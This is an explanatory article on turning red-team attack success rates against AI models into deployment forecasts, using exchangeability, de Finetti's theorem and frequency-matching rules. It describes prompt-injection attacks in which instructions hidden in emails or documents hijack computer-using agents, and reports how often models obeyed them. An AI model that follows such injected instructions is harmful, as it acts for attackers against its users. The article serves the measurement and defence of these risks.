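# Predicting deployment failures from red-team success rates: when matching the observed frequency stops working at larger sample sizes

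## What is a red-team success rate, and what is it used to predict?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to learn how it fails. The attackers may be people, other AI models or both. They try to make the model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as explaining how to make a poison or forwarding a user's private mail to a stranger, and they record how often they succeed. Developers publish many of these success rates, usually as percentages, when they release a model. Customers and regulators then have to use these rates to judge how the model will fare in deployment, where it may face far more attacks than a red team has time to make.

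Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on pre-release testing dated September 1, contains a typical result. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer through the graphical interface. The method was prompt injection: the attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read during its task, such as an email, and succeeds if the model obeys. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. Two succeeded, in two different scenarios, for a rate of 0.07%. (One of the two came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over some requests when a safety filter triggers. Even a count of two can mix two systems.)

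*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. Most of those queries are not attacks, but if one in a million were, a service with a billion queries a day would face a thousand attacks daily. It would pass the 2,800 in the computer-use test before the end of the third day. Attackers can also reach many agents with little effort. Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it.

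### Attempts, targets and judges

An attempt is one try at making the model produce a specified bad output. It counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A target is one harmful request or goal that the attackers want the model to fulfil. They usually make several attempts at each target. In the computer-use test, the 14 scenarios are the targets.

The number of targets and the number of attempts vary widely between studies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 targets and hundreds of thousands of attempts against three Anthropic models. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public competition with the UK AI Security Institute that drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models but targeted only 44 harmful behaviours. Of those attempts, 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Dziemian (2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made over 272,000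 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against each model.

The judge is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For an agent that takes actions, the judge can be a short program. In Anthropic's tests of browser use, for example, a checker inside the test environment verifies whether the injection worked. Free text is harder to score. The *Residual Jailbreak Surface* study has a panel of five AI models review every apparent success and counts it only if at least four agree.

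Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when successes are rare. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, has the formula. If α is the true success rate, then

expected measured rate = (true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α).

If the true success rate is 0.1%, and a judge catches 90% of real successes but also flags 1% of failed attempts as successes, the measured rate is about 1.1%. That is eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of the recorded successes are errors. A published rate well below 1% is therefore reliable only if the judge's false positive rate is even lower.

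### ASR and ASR@k

The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack succeeded. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In the computer-use test, attacks succeeded in 5 of 2,800 attempts (0.18%) against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking on and in 2 (0.07%) against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 did better by attempts. But Opus 5 did better by scenarios, because all five successes against it fell in one of the 14 scenarios, while the two against Fable 5.1 fell in different ones. Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as indistinguishable from noise, and a difference of one scenario is hardly more reliable.

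A success rate over targets is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each target received. ASR@k specifies this number as k and measures the fraction of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For Fable 5.1, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, so its ASR@200 is about 14%. The same 2,800 results also give a success rate of 0.07% per attempt, and both figures are correct.

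If each attempt on one target has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which climbs quickly as k grows. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an example with p = 1% and k = 392, where the chance is 98%. The same chapter reports that Chouldechova and colleagues tested plain harmful prompts on the small model Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting round a model's refusals. When they sampled 50 answers to each prompt at a high randomness setting and counted the best, the success rate was 83%, which could easily be mistaken for the result of a clever attack.

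The formula does not carry over to a whole set of real targets because they differ from one another, so the ASR for one attempt does not determine the ASR@k for many. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, had a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt on every target had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken practically all of the targets.

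These figures also depend on who is attacking. OpenAI found that its automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, succeeded on 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded on 13%. On the 40 coding scenarios in Anthropic's card, Fable 5.1's ASR per attempt was 9.26% against one version of Shade and 56.87% against a version with longer and more varied training. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) therefore argues that 6,000 failed attempts guarantee nothing about someone with a more sophisticated approach. A red team can also have advantages that real attackers typically lack. Anthropic's attacker trained on the same scenarios it then attacked and had many attempts at each. Using a red-team rate to predict deployment failures assumes that real attackers resemble the red team, which is a large assumption whatever the sample size.

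### From a count to a forecast

The evaluation consists of *N* attempts, of which *a* succeed, and deployment consists of *M* further attempts. A predictive rule, *p*(*a*, *N*), assigns a probability to success on the next attempt, given *a* successes in *N* attempts.

The simplest such rule is frequency matching:

p(a, N) = a/N.

Most readers of system cards already predict by matching the observed frequency, even if they don't call it that. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red. A reader who concludes that the next such attack has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding is using this method.

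The rule is easy to compute and audit. It requires no prior opinion about the model, so two people who distrust each other's judgement can still agree on the forecast. And if attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, the observed frequency converges to that chance as N grows.

Other rules exist, though the choice among them hardly matters when there are many successes. Laplace's rule, (a + 1)/(N + 2), adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, it gives 1.1%, while frequency matching gives 1.0%. After 2 successes in 2,800 attempts, it gives 0.11%, about 50% higher than the 0.07% from frequency matching. With no successes, frequency matching gives exactly zero. Shade's human counterparts in the browser test made 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, and none succeeded,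 but few people would conclude that the next attempt was certain to fail.

### Three questions about deployment

Suppose a red team records 10 successes in 1,000 attempts. People tend to use this 1% success rate to answer at least three different questions about what happens next.

p(a, N) describes **the chance that the next attempt succeeds**. Frequency matching estimates it at 10/1,000, or 1%. This is the figure that matters to someone about to give one suspicious document to one agent.

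A red-team success rate can be used to predict the number, or rate, of successes over M further attempts, which matters to a company that has to budget for cleaning up after successful attacks. If the order of attempts carries no information (a condition called exchangeability), then given what is known today, every further attempt has the same chance of success as the next one, and the expected number of successes is M times that chance. If the chance is 1%, the expected number over a million attempts is 10,000.

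But two people can agree on the expected number of successes and still disagree about which totals are likely. Suppose Ann and Ben both give the next attempt a 1% chance of success. Ann is sure that the underlying rate is 1% and that attempts are independent. Ben thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, and a result of 10 successes in 1,000 attempts would not rule out either rate. For both, the expected number of successes in a million attempts is 10,000. Ann is confident that the total will be within a few hundred of that number, while Ben is confident that it will be near either 5,000 or 15,000.

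For some harms a single success is a catastrophe, so the quantity to predict is **the chance of at least one success in M attempts**, and the total number of successes hardly matters. Jones and colleagues set up their forecasting problem this way, with deployment queries as the attempts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of that work, gives the example of a jailbreak that looks entirely ineffective over thousands of tests but works at least once in a million real attempts.

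Ann and Ben agree exactly about the next attempt, but their disagreement about the chance of a clean run, one with no successes, grows with the number of attempts, M. Over the next 100 attempts, Ann puts the chance of at least one success at 63% and Ben at 59%. Over the next 1,000, both think a success is nearly certain, but Ann puts the chance of a clean run at about 1 in 23,000 and Ben at about 1 in 300.

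So a value for p(10, 1000) does not settle the other two quantities. A rule might, because a rule also applies after the next attempt, and after the one that follows. Someone who says 1% now, on the ground that 1% is the observed frequency, has the same ground for saying 10/1,001 if the next attempt fails and 11/1,001 if it succeeds. Multiplying such steps together gives the probability of any sequence of future results. For 1,000 failures in a row it is

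(990/1,000) × (991/1,001) × … × (1,989/1,999),

or about 1 in 1,050. That is some twenty times likelier than on Ann's view, in which the 1% never moves. "Predict the frequency you saw" therefore means one thing as a single forecast at N = 1,000 and something different as a policy for every sample size up to 2,000.

The policy also covers results that the red team did not get. A forecaster who would have said 0.2% after 2 successes and 5% after 50 is describing one set of beliefs, held before the first attempt, so all of those answers must be consistent under the rules of probability. This may be easy to arrange at one sample size. Each larger sample size at which the forecast must also match the observed frequency adds more conditions, and the forecaster may reject the beliefs that satisfy all of them once they are written out. The same person may therefore be unable to extend a rule that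 is reasonable at N attempts to N + M.

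## What does it mean for a finite set of attempts to be exchangeable?

A forecaster treats a set of attempts as exchangeable if the probability they assign to each sequence of results depends only on how many successes it contains. With three attempts, the forecaster must give the same probability to a lone success in first, second or third place. The three sequences with two successes must also share one probability, which can differ from the one shared by the single-success sequences. The definition does not restrict how likely each number of successes is.

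The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory on this condition in a 1928 congress paper, now in English thanks to Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015), in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. Tosses of one coin, always thrown the same way, meet the condition even if the coin may be biased. Shots at a target by one marksman do not, because the marksman improves with practice and later tires, so hits tend to cluster. (A red team that learns as it goes looks more like the marksman, so the condition can fail in a real evaluation.)

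Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, describes exchangeability as a choice to ignore everything about a population except the values in the sample. For a red team, that means ignoring who typed each attempt and on which day, and keeping only the count of successes. Any subset of exchangeable attempts is also exchangeable, so if a forecaster treats evaluation and deployment attempts as one exchangeable series, the evaluation attempts on their own are exchangeable.

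### Why exchangeable attempts can teach and independent ones cannot

Independence is a much stronger condition. Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that treating observations as independent rules out learning from them, since the probability of the next result stays the same whatever came before. Ann, for example, was sure that the underlying rate was 1%, so even a hundred successes in a row would leave her forecast at 1%.

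Ben, who thought 0.5% and 1.5% equally likely, treats the attempts as exchangeable but not independent. If the next attempt succeeds, the higher rate becomes three times as probable as the lower one, and his forecast for the following attempt rises from 1% to 1.25%. If it fails, his forecast falls to about 0.997%. The attempts are dependent in Ben's beliefs because he learns from each result about the rate that all the attempts share, even if no attempt physically affects another.

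### Every finite case is a mixture of urns

Let T = N + M be the total number of attempts in evaluation and deployment, and let A be the number of successes among them. Before any attempts are made, a forecaster can assign a probability, P(A in T), to each value of A from 0 to T. If the attempts are exchangeable, these probabilities determine the probability of every possible sequence of successes and failures.

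Suppose for a moment that A is known. The A successes can fall among the T attempts in C(T, A) ways, where C(T, A) is the number of ways to choose A things from T, and exchangeability makes all of these orderings equally likely. The situation is the same as drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, when A of the T balls carry a 1 and the rest carry a 0. The first n draws are equally likely to be any of the C(T, n) possible sets of n balls. Of these sets, C(A, a) × C(T − A, n − a) contain exactly a successes. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of a successes in n attempts for a known A, and averaging over the forecaster's beliefs about A gives

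P(a in n) = Σ [C(A, a) × C(T − A, n − a) / C(T, n)] × P(A in T),

where the sum runs over A from 0 to T.

This formula appears in de Finetti's 1928 paper and in Lad and Sanfilippo (2019), *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain*, the source of the results on frequency matching that come next. Every exchangeable belief about T attempts has this form, and any non-negative weights P(A in T) that sum to 1 produce an exchangeable belief. For 20 attempts, 21 numbers are enough to specify such a belief, even though there are 1,048,576 possible sequences.

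Suppose there are two evaluation attempts and two deployment attempts, so T = 4. The forecaster assigns a probability of 50% to no successes among the four, 30% to exactly one and 20% to exactly two.

| Successes in all four (A) | Belief, P(A in 4) | Chance of 0 in the first two | Chance of 1 in the first two | Chance of 2 in the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
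| 2 | 20% | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | | 68.3% | 28.3% | 3.3% |

Suppose the evaluation produces one success. The forecaster gave this result a probability of 28.3%, of which 15 points came from A = 1, which leaves no successes for deployment, and 13.3 came from A = 2, which leaves one. The chance that one success remains is therefore 47%. It is equally likely to be the third or the fourth attempt, so the forecast for the third is about 24%. The same calculation gives 16% after no successes. After two successes it gives zero, because the forecaster was certain that there would be at most two.

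So the forecast rises with the first success and collapses with the second. That looks odd, but it breaks no rule of probability. In general,

p(a, N) = (expected value of A, given a successes in N, minus a) / M,

which is the expected number of successes still to come divided by the number of attempts still to come. The formula contains no underlying success rate. The only unknown is A, a number that someone could count when deployment ends.

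### De Finetti's theorem for infinite sequences

If the attempts could go on for ever, the urn would be so large that removing a ball made no difference to the next draw. The fraction A/T would turn into a long-run success rate, θ. De Finetti's theorem makes this exact. If every finite stretch of an infinite sequence of 0-1 results is exchangeable, there is one and only one distribution μ over the values of θ from 0 to 1 such that, for every n,

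P(a in n) = C(n, a) ∫ θ^a (1 − θ)^(n − a) dμ(θ).

This μ is the mixing distribution. The forecaster's probabilities are the same as if someone had picked a coin at random according to μ, without showing its bias, and then tossed it n times. Ann's mixing distribution puts all its weight on 1%, and Ben's puts half on 0.5% and half on 1.5%. A mixing distribution that spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1 gives Laplace's rule, (a + 1)/(N + 2). De Finetti derived the rule this way and complained that people abused it, since it is exact only in that special case.

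The random choice of a coin describes beliefs and doesn't have to correspond to a real event. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with an urn of unknown composition. Its contents are fixed all along, and the mixing distribution expresses only what the observer doesn't know about them.

Every mixture of coin tosses is exchangeable at every length, but a finite set of exchangeable attempts need not be a mixture of coin tosses. *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability* (Diaconis, 1977) gives the smallest example, in which exactly one of two attempts succeeds and each is equally likely to be the one. For instance, two attackers might try to talk an agent into handing over a single-use gift code. If a forecaster is sure that one of them will get it but has no idea which, the two attempts are exchangeable for that forecaster.

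No mixture of coins can produce this belief. The review *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) gives a short proof. Two successes have probability zero, so the average of θ² under μ must be zero, which means all the weight is on θ = 0. Two failures also have probability zero, so the average of (1 − θ)² must be zero, which means all the weight is on θ = 1 and contradicts the first result.

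### When a belief about a few attempts extends to more

A belief about n attempts is extendible to T attempts if some exchangeable belief about all T gives the same probabilities for the first n. The gift-code belief cannot be extended even to three attempts. If a third attempt were exchangeable with the first two, every pair among the three would have to contain exactly one success. All three results would then have to differ from one another, which is impossible because each attempt can only succeed or fail.

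The same happens with any number of attempts. Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2016), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, note that someone who is certain how many of n attempts will succeed can't extend that belief to a larger exchangeable set, unless they expect all n to succeed or all n to fail. With one more attempt, every choice of n attempts would need to have the same number of successes. Swapping one attempt for another could then never change the count, so all the results would have to be equal. This restriction applies to beliefs held before the results are in. A red team that has counted 10 successes in 1,000 attempts knows its total exactly, but if it thought other totals were possible beforehand, it may still be able to extend its beliefs to more attempts.

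Weaker versions of the gift-code belief can hold in a longer series, but only up to a certain length. Suppose each of two attempts has an even chance of success, and the forecaster gives probability w to exactly one of them succeeding. The urn formula gives the largest possible w if the two attempts belong to a longer exchangeable series. It is 2/3 for a series of three or four attempts, 5/9 for ten, and about 50.5% for a hundred. For an infinite series it is 50%, the same as for two tosses of a fair coin. A forecaster with w = 55% can therefore hold that belief consistently in a series of 10 attempts but not 11.

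What limits these beliefs is negative correlation: one attacker's success makes the other's less likely. Let v be the variance of a single result and c the covariance between two of them. The variance of the total number of successes is Tv + T(T − 1)c, and since a variance cannot be negative, the correlation c/v is at least

−1/(T − 1).

The limit is −1 for two attempts, −1/2 for three and about −0.001 for 1,001. Mai (2019) notes in *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* that it reaches zero for an infinite series. Not falling below the limit is necessary but not sufficient. The forecaster with w = 55% has a correlation of −0.1, exactly the limit for 11 attempts, but reaching it would require 5.5 successes every time, which is impossible.

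A positive correlation does not guarantee an extension either. Three exchangeable attempts could have a 50% chance of no successes and a 50% chance of exactly two, which gives any two of the results a correlation of +0.25. But no fourth exchangeable attempt can be added, because any three of the four would have to contain either no successes or two. That is possible only if all four fail, which contradicts the 50% chance of two successes. Konstantopoulos and Yuan make the same point with a pair of variables that can each take four values.

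For 0-1 results, a forecaster's exchangeable belief about n attempts can be extended to T exchangeable attempts exactly when some set of non-negative weights P(A in T), summing to 1, reproduces the forecaster's probabilities for every count in n attempts. Each possible total A corresponds to a point, and the forecaster's belief must lie in the convex hull of these T + 1 points. A computer can check this by linear programming.

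Konstantopoulos and Yuan prove a criterion that also covers far more general kinds of result and can be stated in terms of bets. For each possible list of T results, a bet on the first n results has an average payoff over all the ways of drawing n results from the list. If the forecaster's expected payoff on some bet is larger in absolute value than every one of these averages, the belief does not extend to T. If there is no such bet, the belief does extend, under technical conditions that 0-1 results always meet. With the gift code, a bet that pays 1 when exactly one of two attempts succeeds has an expected payoff of 1, but no list of three results gives an average above 2/3, so the belief does not extend to three attempts.

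A separate test checks whether a belief about n attempts extends to an infinite series. It uses the probabilities that the first attempt succeeds, that the first two both succeed, and so on up to n. By de Finetti's theorem, these must be the averages of θ, θ² and so on under some mixing distribution. Mai uses this classical moment-matching problem to cover the 0-1 case. Konstantopoulos and Yuan also show that a belief which extends to every finite T extends to an infinite series. This needs proof because the extension to 1,000 attempts need not be the start of the extension to 2,000.

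Infinitely extendible beliefs are a small minority when n is large. If you pick a distribution over the number of successes uniformly at random, the chance that it is a mixture of coin tosses is 2/3 for two attempts, 30% for three, 9% for four and 2% for five. The blog notes *deFinetti's Theorem Part II* describe this share as going to zero very quickly. Such beliefs may still be common among real forecasters, because they don't choose beliefs uniformly at random, and most of the excluded beliefs are jagged distributions that few people would find natural.

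The coin-toss formula also works for every finite exchangeable belief if the weights can be negative. Konstantopoulos and Yuan credit the result for 0-1 outcomes to Jaynes and the general version to Kerns and Székely. For the gift code, one can put a weight of 2 on a fair coin, −1/2 on a coin that always succeeds and −1/2 on one that always fails. The weights sum to 1. In two attempts, the probability of exactly one success is 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the probability of two successes is 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0. But with the same weights, three successes in three attempts would have probability 2 × 1/8 − 1/2 = −1/4. A signed mixture that is valid for n attempts can give negative probabilities for n + 1, so it does not justify forecasts beyond n attempts.

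### How far a finite sample can be from coin tossing

When the evaluation is a small part of a long exchangeable series, its results are distributed almost like a mixture of independent draws. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) shows that, for the first k of n exchangeable results that can each take c values, the variation distance to the nearest such mixture is at most 2ck/n. With 0-1 results, c is 2, so the bound is 4k/n, or 4N/T for N evaluation attempts out of T in all.

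Gavalakis and colleagues define variation distance as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 2. The proof compares drawing from the urn with and without replacement. Its mixing distribution is the forecaster's belief about A/T, the success rate over the whole series.

For an evaluation of 1,000 attempts out of a billion in total, the bound is 4 × 1,000/1,000,000,000 = 0.000004. If the forecaster's beliefs about the billion attempts are exchangeable, some mixture of coin tosses matches the forecaster's probability for every event in the evaluation to within half the bound, or 0.000002.

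Now suppose the evaluation covers 1,000 attempts from a fixed pool of 1,500, such as a library of attack prompts that the red team will try once each. The bound is 4 × 1,000/1,500, or about 2.67. No two distributions can be further apart than 2, so the bound gives no information here, or whenever the evaluation covers at least half of the series.

An uninformative bound does not prove that the gap is large. Ben's beliefs are a mixture of coin tosses at any length, so his gap is zero even in the pool of 1,500. For other beliefs, the gap can be substantial. Suppose a forecaster is certain that exactly 15 of the 1,500 prompts work. The number of successes among the first 1,000 then has a standard deviation of about 1.8, against 3.1 for a coin with a 1% bias. The coin would produce more than 15 successes about 5% of the time, which is impossible in the pool. No proof could give a bound that shrinks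 faster as the horizon grows, because *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates Diaconis and Freedman's result that, for an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, the gap grows roughly in proportion to the fraction drawn.

The tiny figure for the billion-attempt horizon applies only to the 1,000 evaluation attempts, not to the deployment that follows. For the whole series, k equals n and the bound is 4, which is twice the largest possible distance, so it places no constraint. Suppose one forecaster is certain that exactly one of the billion attempts will succeed, and another thinks each attempt has an independent one-in-a-billion chance. Both put the probability of a success during the evaluation at about one in a million, and no one could realistically tell the two forecasts apart with an evaluation of that size. Over the full billion attempts, the first forecaster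 is certain of a success, while the second puts the chance at 63%. For failures this rare, the bound is weak even within the evaluation, because one in a million is smaller than the permitted error of 0.000002.

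## What must you believe for your prediction to equal the observed frequency?

The urn formula turns a belief about the total number of successes into a forecast for the next attempt. Someone reading a system card usually starts with a rule for forecasting the next attempt, such as frequency matching, and no stated belief about the total. If the attempts are exchangeable, you can recover the belief from the rule alone.

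### From a rule back to a belief

Let q(a) be the probability of a successes in N + 1 attempts, meaning the N attempts of the evaluation and one more. Take a particular record of N attempts that contains a successes. If the next attempt succeeds, the record becomes a sequence with a + 1 successes. There are C(N + 1, a + 1) such sequences and exchangeability makes them equally likely, so this one has probability q(a + 1)/C(N + 1, a + 1). If the next attempt fails, the resulting sequence has probability q(a)/C(N + 1, a). The ratio of these two probabilities is the odds of success on the next attempt, p(a, N)/(1 − p(a, N)). Rearranging gives

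q(a + 1)/q(a) = [(N + 1 − a)/(a + 1)] × p(a, N)/(1 − p(a, N)).

An evaluation of N attempts has N + 1 possible counts, from 0 to N, so a complete rule gives N + 1 of these ratios. The ratios and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 determine every q(a). Ann forecasts 1% whatever the count, so the formula gives her the binomial distribution for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time.

Lad and Sanfilippo point out that the inversion always works when the forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1. Every such list of N + 1 forecasts corresponds to exactly one exchangeable belief about N + 1 attempts. So at a single sample size, any such list is coherent, meaning that no set of bets at those probabilities would guarantee the forecaster a loss. A forecaster could even coherently say 90% after no successes in 1,000 attempts and 10% after 1,000 successes, but may not want to hold the belief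 that the formula returns.

The formula needs less than full exchangeability. Lad and Scozzafava, in *On the predictive use of insufficient statistics*, show that it holds if, whenever a of the N + 1 attempts succeed, the last attempt has probability a/(N + 1) of being one of them. They study the beliefs that meet this condition at every sample size up to N + 1. For six attempts, specifying such a belief takes 48 free numbers, compared with 6 for an exchangeable belief and 63 for an unrestricted one. Some forecasters who think the order of attempts matters must therefore use the same formula.

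### Matching at every count

Suppose a forecaster wants p(a, N) = a/N for every count a from 0 to N. After N failures the forecast is zero, so N failures followed by one success has probability zero. By exchangeability, every other sequence of N + 1 attempts with exactly one success also has probability zero, so q(1) = 0.

The forecasts at counts 1 to N − 1 are all below 1, so each of q(2) to q(N) is a finite multiple of the term before it. Since q(1) is zero, they are all zero too. Only q(0) and q(N + 1) can be positive, so the forecaster must have been certain before the first attempt that either every attempt would fail or every attempt would succeed.

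This is absurd for a red team. The forecaster's rule gives 1% after 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, but the forecaster assigned zero probability to that result and to every other mixture of successes and failures. The problem comes from matching the frequency when it is 0% or 100%, which few people would want to do anyway.

### Matching at mixed counts

Call a count mixed if the record contains at least one success and at least one failure. A more reasonable forecaster matches the frequency at mixed counts and chooses the forecasts after 0 and N successes in some other way. Putting a/N into the inversion formula gives, for a from 1 to N − 1,

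q(a + 1)/q(a) = a(N + 1 − a) / [(a + 1)(N − a)].

The product a(N + 1 − a) × q(a) therefore has the same value for every a from 1 to N. For some constant c,

q(a) = c / [a(N + 1 − a)].

The probabilities at the two ends, q(0) and q(N + 1), can take any values as long as all the probabilities sum to 1. This result is Lad and Sanfilippo's Theorem 1.

With N = 3 there are four attempts in all, and the mixed totals are 1, 2 and 3. Their probabilities are in the ratio 1/3 : 1/4 : 1/3, or 4 : 3 : 4. If the forecaster puts 28% on a total of 0 and 28% on a total of 4, the remaining 44% is split into 16%, 12% and 16% for totals of 1, 2 and 3.

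| Successes in four attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 28% | 16% | 12% | 16% | 28% |

Suppose the first three attempts produce one success. Either the total is one and the fourth attempt fails, which has probability 16% × 3/4 = 12%, or the total is two and the fourth attempt succeeds, which has probability 12% × 1/2 = 6%. The forecast is therefore 6/18, or 1/3, as required. The same calculation gives 12/18, or 2/3, after two successes, 1/8 after none, and 7/8 after three. Changing the 28% assigned to totals of zero and four would change the 1/8 and 7/8 forecasts, but not the 1/3 and 2/3.

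The belief over mixed counts is symmetric, since swapping a with N + 1 − a leaves the formula unchanged. For 1,001 attempts, 10 successes must be exactly as probable as 991, which a team about to test a model trained to refuse harmful requests would be unlikely to believe. The forecaster also can't be confident that the success rate will be low but above zero. The probability of between 5 and 20 successes, a rate of roughly 0.5% to 2%, is at most about 10%, and between 981 and 996 successes must be equally probable.

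Matching at mixed counts also has consequences for smaller samples. Suppose that the record so far contains a successes in N − 1 attempts, and consider the next two. A success followed by a failure must be as likely as a failure followed by a success, which means that

p(a, N − 1) × [1 − p(a + 1, N)] = [1 − p(a, N − 1)] × p(a, N).

If the forecasts after N attempts are a/N and (a + 1)/N, the only value of p(a, N − 1) that satisfies this is a/(N − 1). A forecaster who matches the observed frequency at all mixed counts for one sample size must therefore do so for every smaller one. For example, a forecaster who would match every mixed count after 1,000 attempts must also give the next attempt a 50% chance after one success in two, even though people often trust an observed frequency because the sample is large.

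Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that a predictive rule must meet to produce an exchangeable sequence. The forecast must depend only on the counts, and the next two results must be equally likely in either order. Frequency matching meets both conditions once the record contains at least one success and one failure, so checking the rule only at such counts reveals no problem. After 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, for example, a success followed by a failure has probability 10/1,000 × 990/1,001, and a failure followed by a success has the same probability, 990/1,000 × 10/1,001. The strange beliefs concern an earlier stage, when the record could still have turned out to be all successes or all failures.

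### What a longer horizon does to the belief

The chance that the first two attempts differ measures this well, because a record becomes mixed as soon as two results differ. If a of the N + 1 attempts succeed, that chance is 2a(N + 1 − a)/[N(N + 1)]. Multiplying it by q(a) cancels the factor a(N + 1 − a), so every mixed count contributes the same amount, and the N contributions sum to 2c/(N + 1).

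The constant c is limited because probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. Let w be the forecaster's total probability for mixed counts in N + 1 attempts, and let H(N) be the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Adding up q(a) from 1 to N gives w = 2c × H(N)/(N + 1), and so

P(the first two attempts differ) = w/H(N) ≤ 1/H(N).

In the example with four attempts, w is 44% and H(3) is 11/6, so the chance is 24%. The harmonic sum grows without limit, though only about as fast as the natural logarithm of N, so a forecaster who keeps matching as N grows must become more and more certain that the first two attempts will agree. The table shows the largest possible chance that the first two attempts differ, and how much of the belief in mixed counts remains at moderate success rates.

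| Evaluation attempts, N | Largest chance that the first two differ | Share of the belief in mixed counts at rates of 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.3% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 13.4% | 61% |
| 1 million | 6.9% | 32% |
| 1 billion | 4.7% | 22% |

For the limit in the middle column to fall to 1%, N would have to be about 1.5 × 10^43. The collapse towards the two ends does occur, but no feasible evaluation is large enough to come close to completing it.

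It can be reasonable to think there is only a small chance that two attempts differ. Ann, who is sure of a 1% rate, puts that chance at about 2%. But she could not match the observed frequency and stay confident in a rate near 1%, because the rule spreads the belief in mixed counts widely across success rates. Each tenfold range of rates below 1% gets about the same share of that belief, and so does each corresponding range above 99%.

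The same argument covers a longer opening stretch. For the first m attempts,

P(the first m attempts are mixed) = w × H(m − 1)/H(N).

If m stays fixed while N grows, this goes to zero. A forecaster who matches the observed frequency at a horizon of a billion attempts must therefore assign a probability of at least 65% to a red team's first 1,000 attempts either all failing or all succeeding.

Lad and Sanfilippo's Theorem 2 is meant to express this collapse, but its printed form is too strong. It requires the probability of a mixed count among all N + 1 attempts to go to zero as N grows. This is false if the forecaster may choose a new belief at each N. Theorem 1 allows the forecaster to assign zero probability to all successes and to all failures every time, which makes the probability of a mixed count 1 at every N. Their proof bounds the probability of a mixed count among a fixed number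 of initial attempts, and the conclusion holds for these.

Suppose a forecaster wants one belief that matches the observed frequency at mixed counts for every N. Under that belief, the chance that the first two attempts differ is the same for every N and can't exceed 1/H(N) for any N, so it must be zero. Lad and Scozzafava call matching at every N incoherent for this reason, though they consider only beliefs that give every count a positive probability.

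De Finetti's own theory is more permissive, because it allows forecasts conditional on events of probability zero. It also requires only finite additivity, so infinitely many possibilities can each have probability zero and still have a positive probability together. Lad and Sanfilippo describe a limiting belief of this kind, which gives probability zero to the exact success rates 0 and 1 and to any range of rates that keeps some distance from both. All of the probability is arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but not at either, in what de Finetti called adherent masses. Such a belief may be coherent in de Finetti's sense, but it is no more attractive to someone who expects a success rate of a few per cent.

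You can avoid these consequences by matching the frequency only over a limited range of counts, or by accepting a small mismatch almost everywhere.

### Rules that extend to any sample size

The Beta rules take the second course. For two positive numbers α and β,

p(a, N) = (a + α)/(N + α + β).

The rule adds α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the record, and Laplace's rule is the case α = β = 1. The general rule's mixing distribution is the Beta distribution, whose density at a success rate θ is proportional to θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1). Because this is an ordinary distribution over coins, you can consistently use the rule at every sample size.

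The price is that it almost never equals the observed frequency. The difference between the two is

(a + α)/(N + α + β) − a/N = [Nα − (α + β)a] / [N(N + α + β)],

which is zero only when a/N = α/(α + β). The fraction on the right is the forecast before any attempts. So the forecaster matches the frequency exactly only when it turns out just as predicted. With α = 1 and β = 99, for example, the initial forecast is 1%. After 10 successes in 1,000 attempts it is 11/1,100, still 1%. But after 2 successes it is 0.27% where the frequency is 0.2%, and after 50 it is 4.6% where the frequency is 5%.

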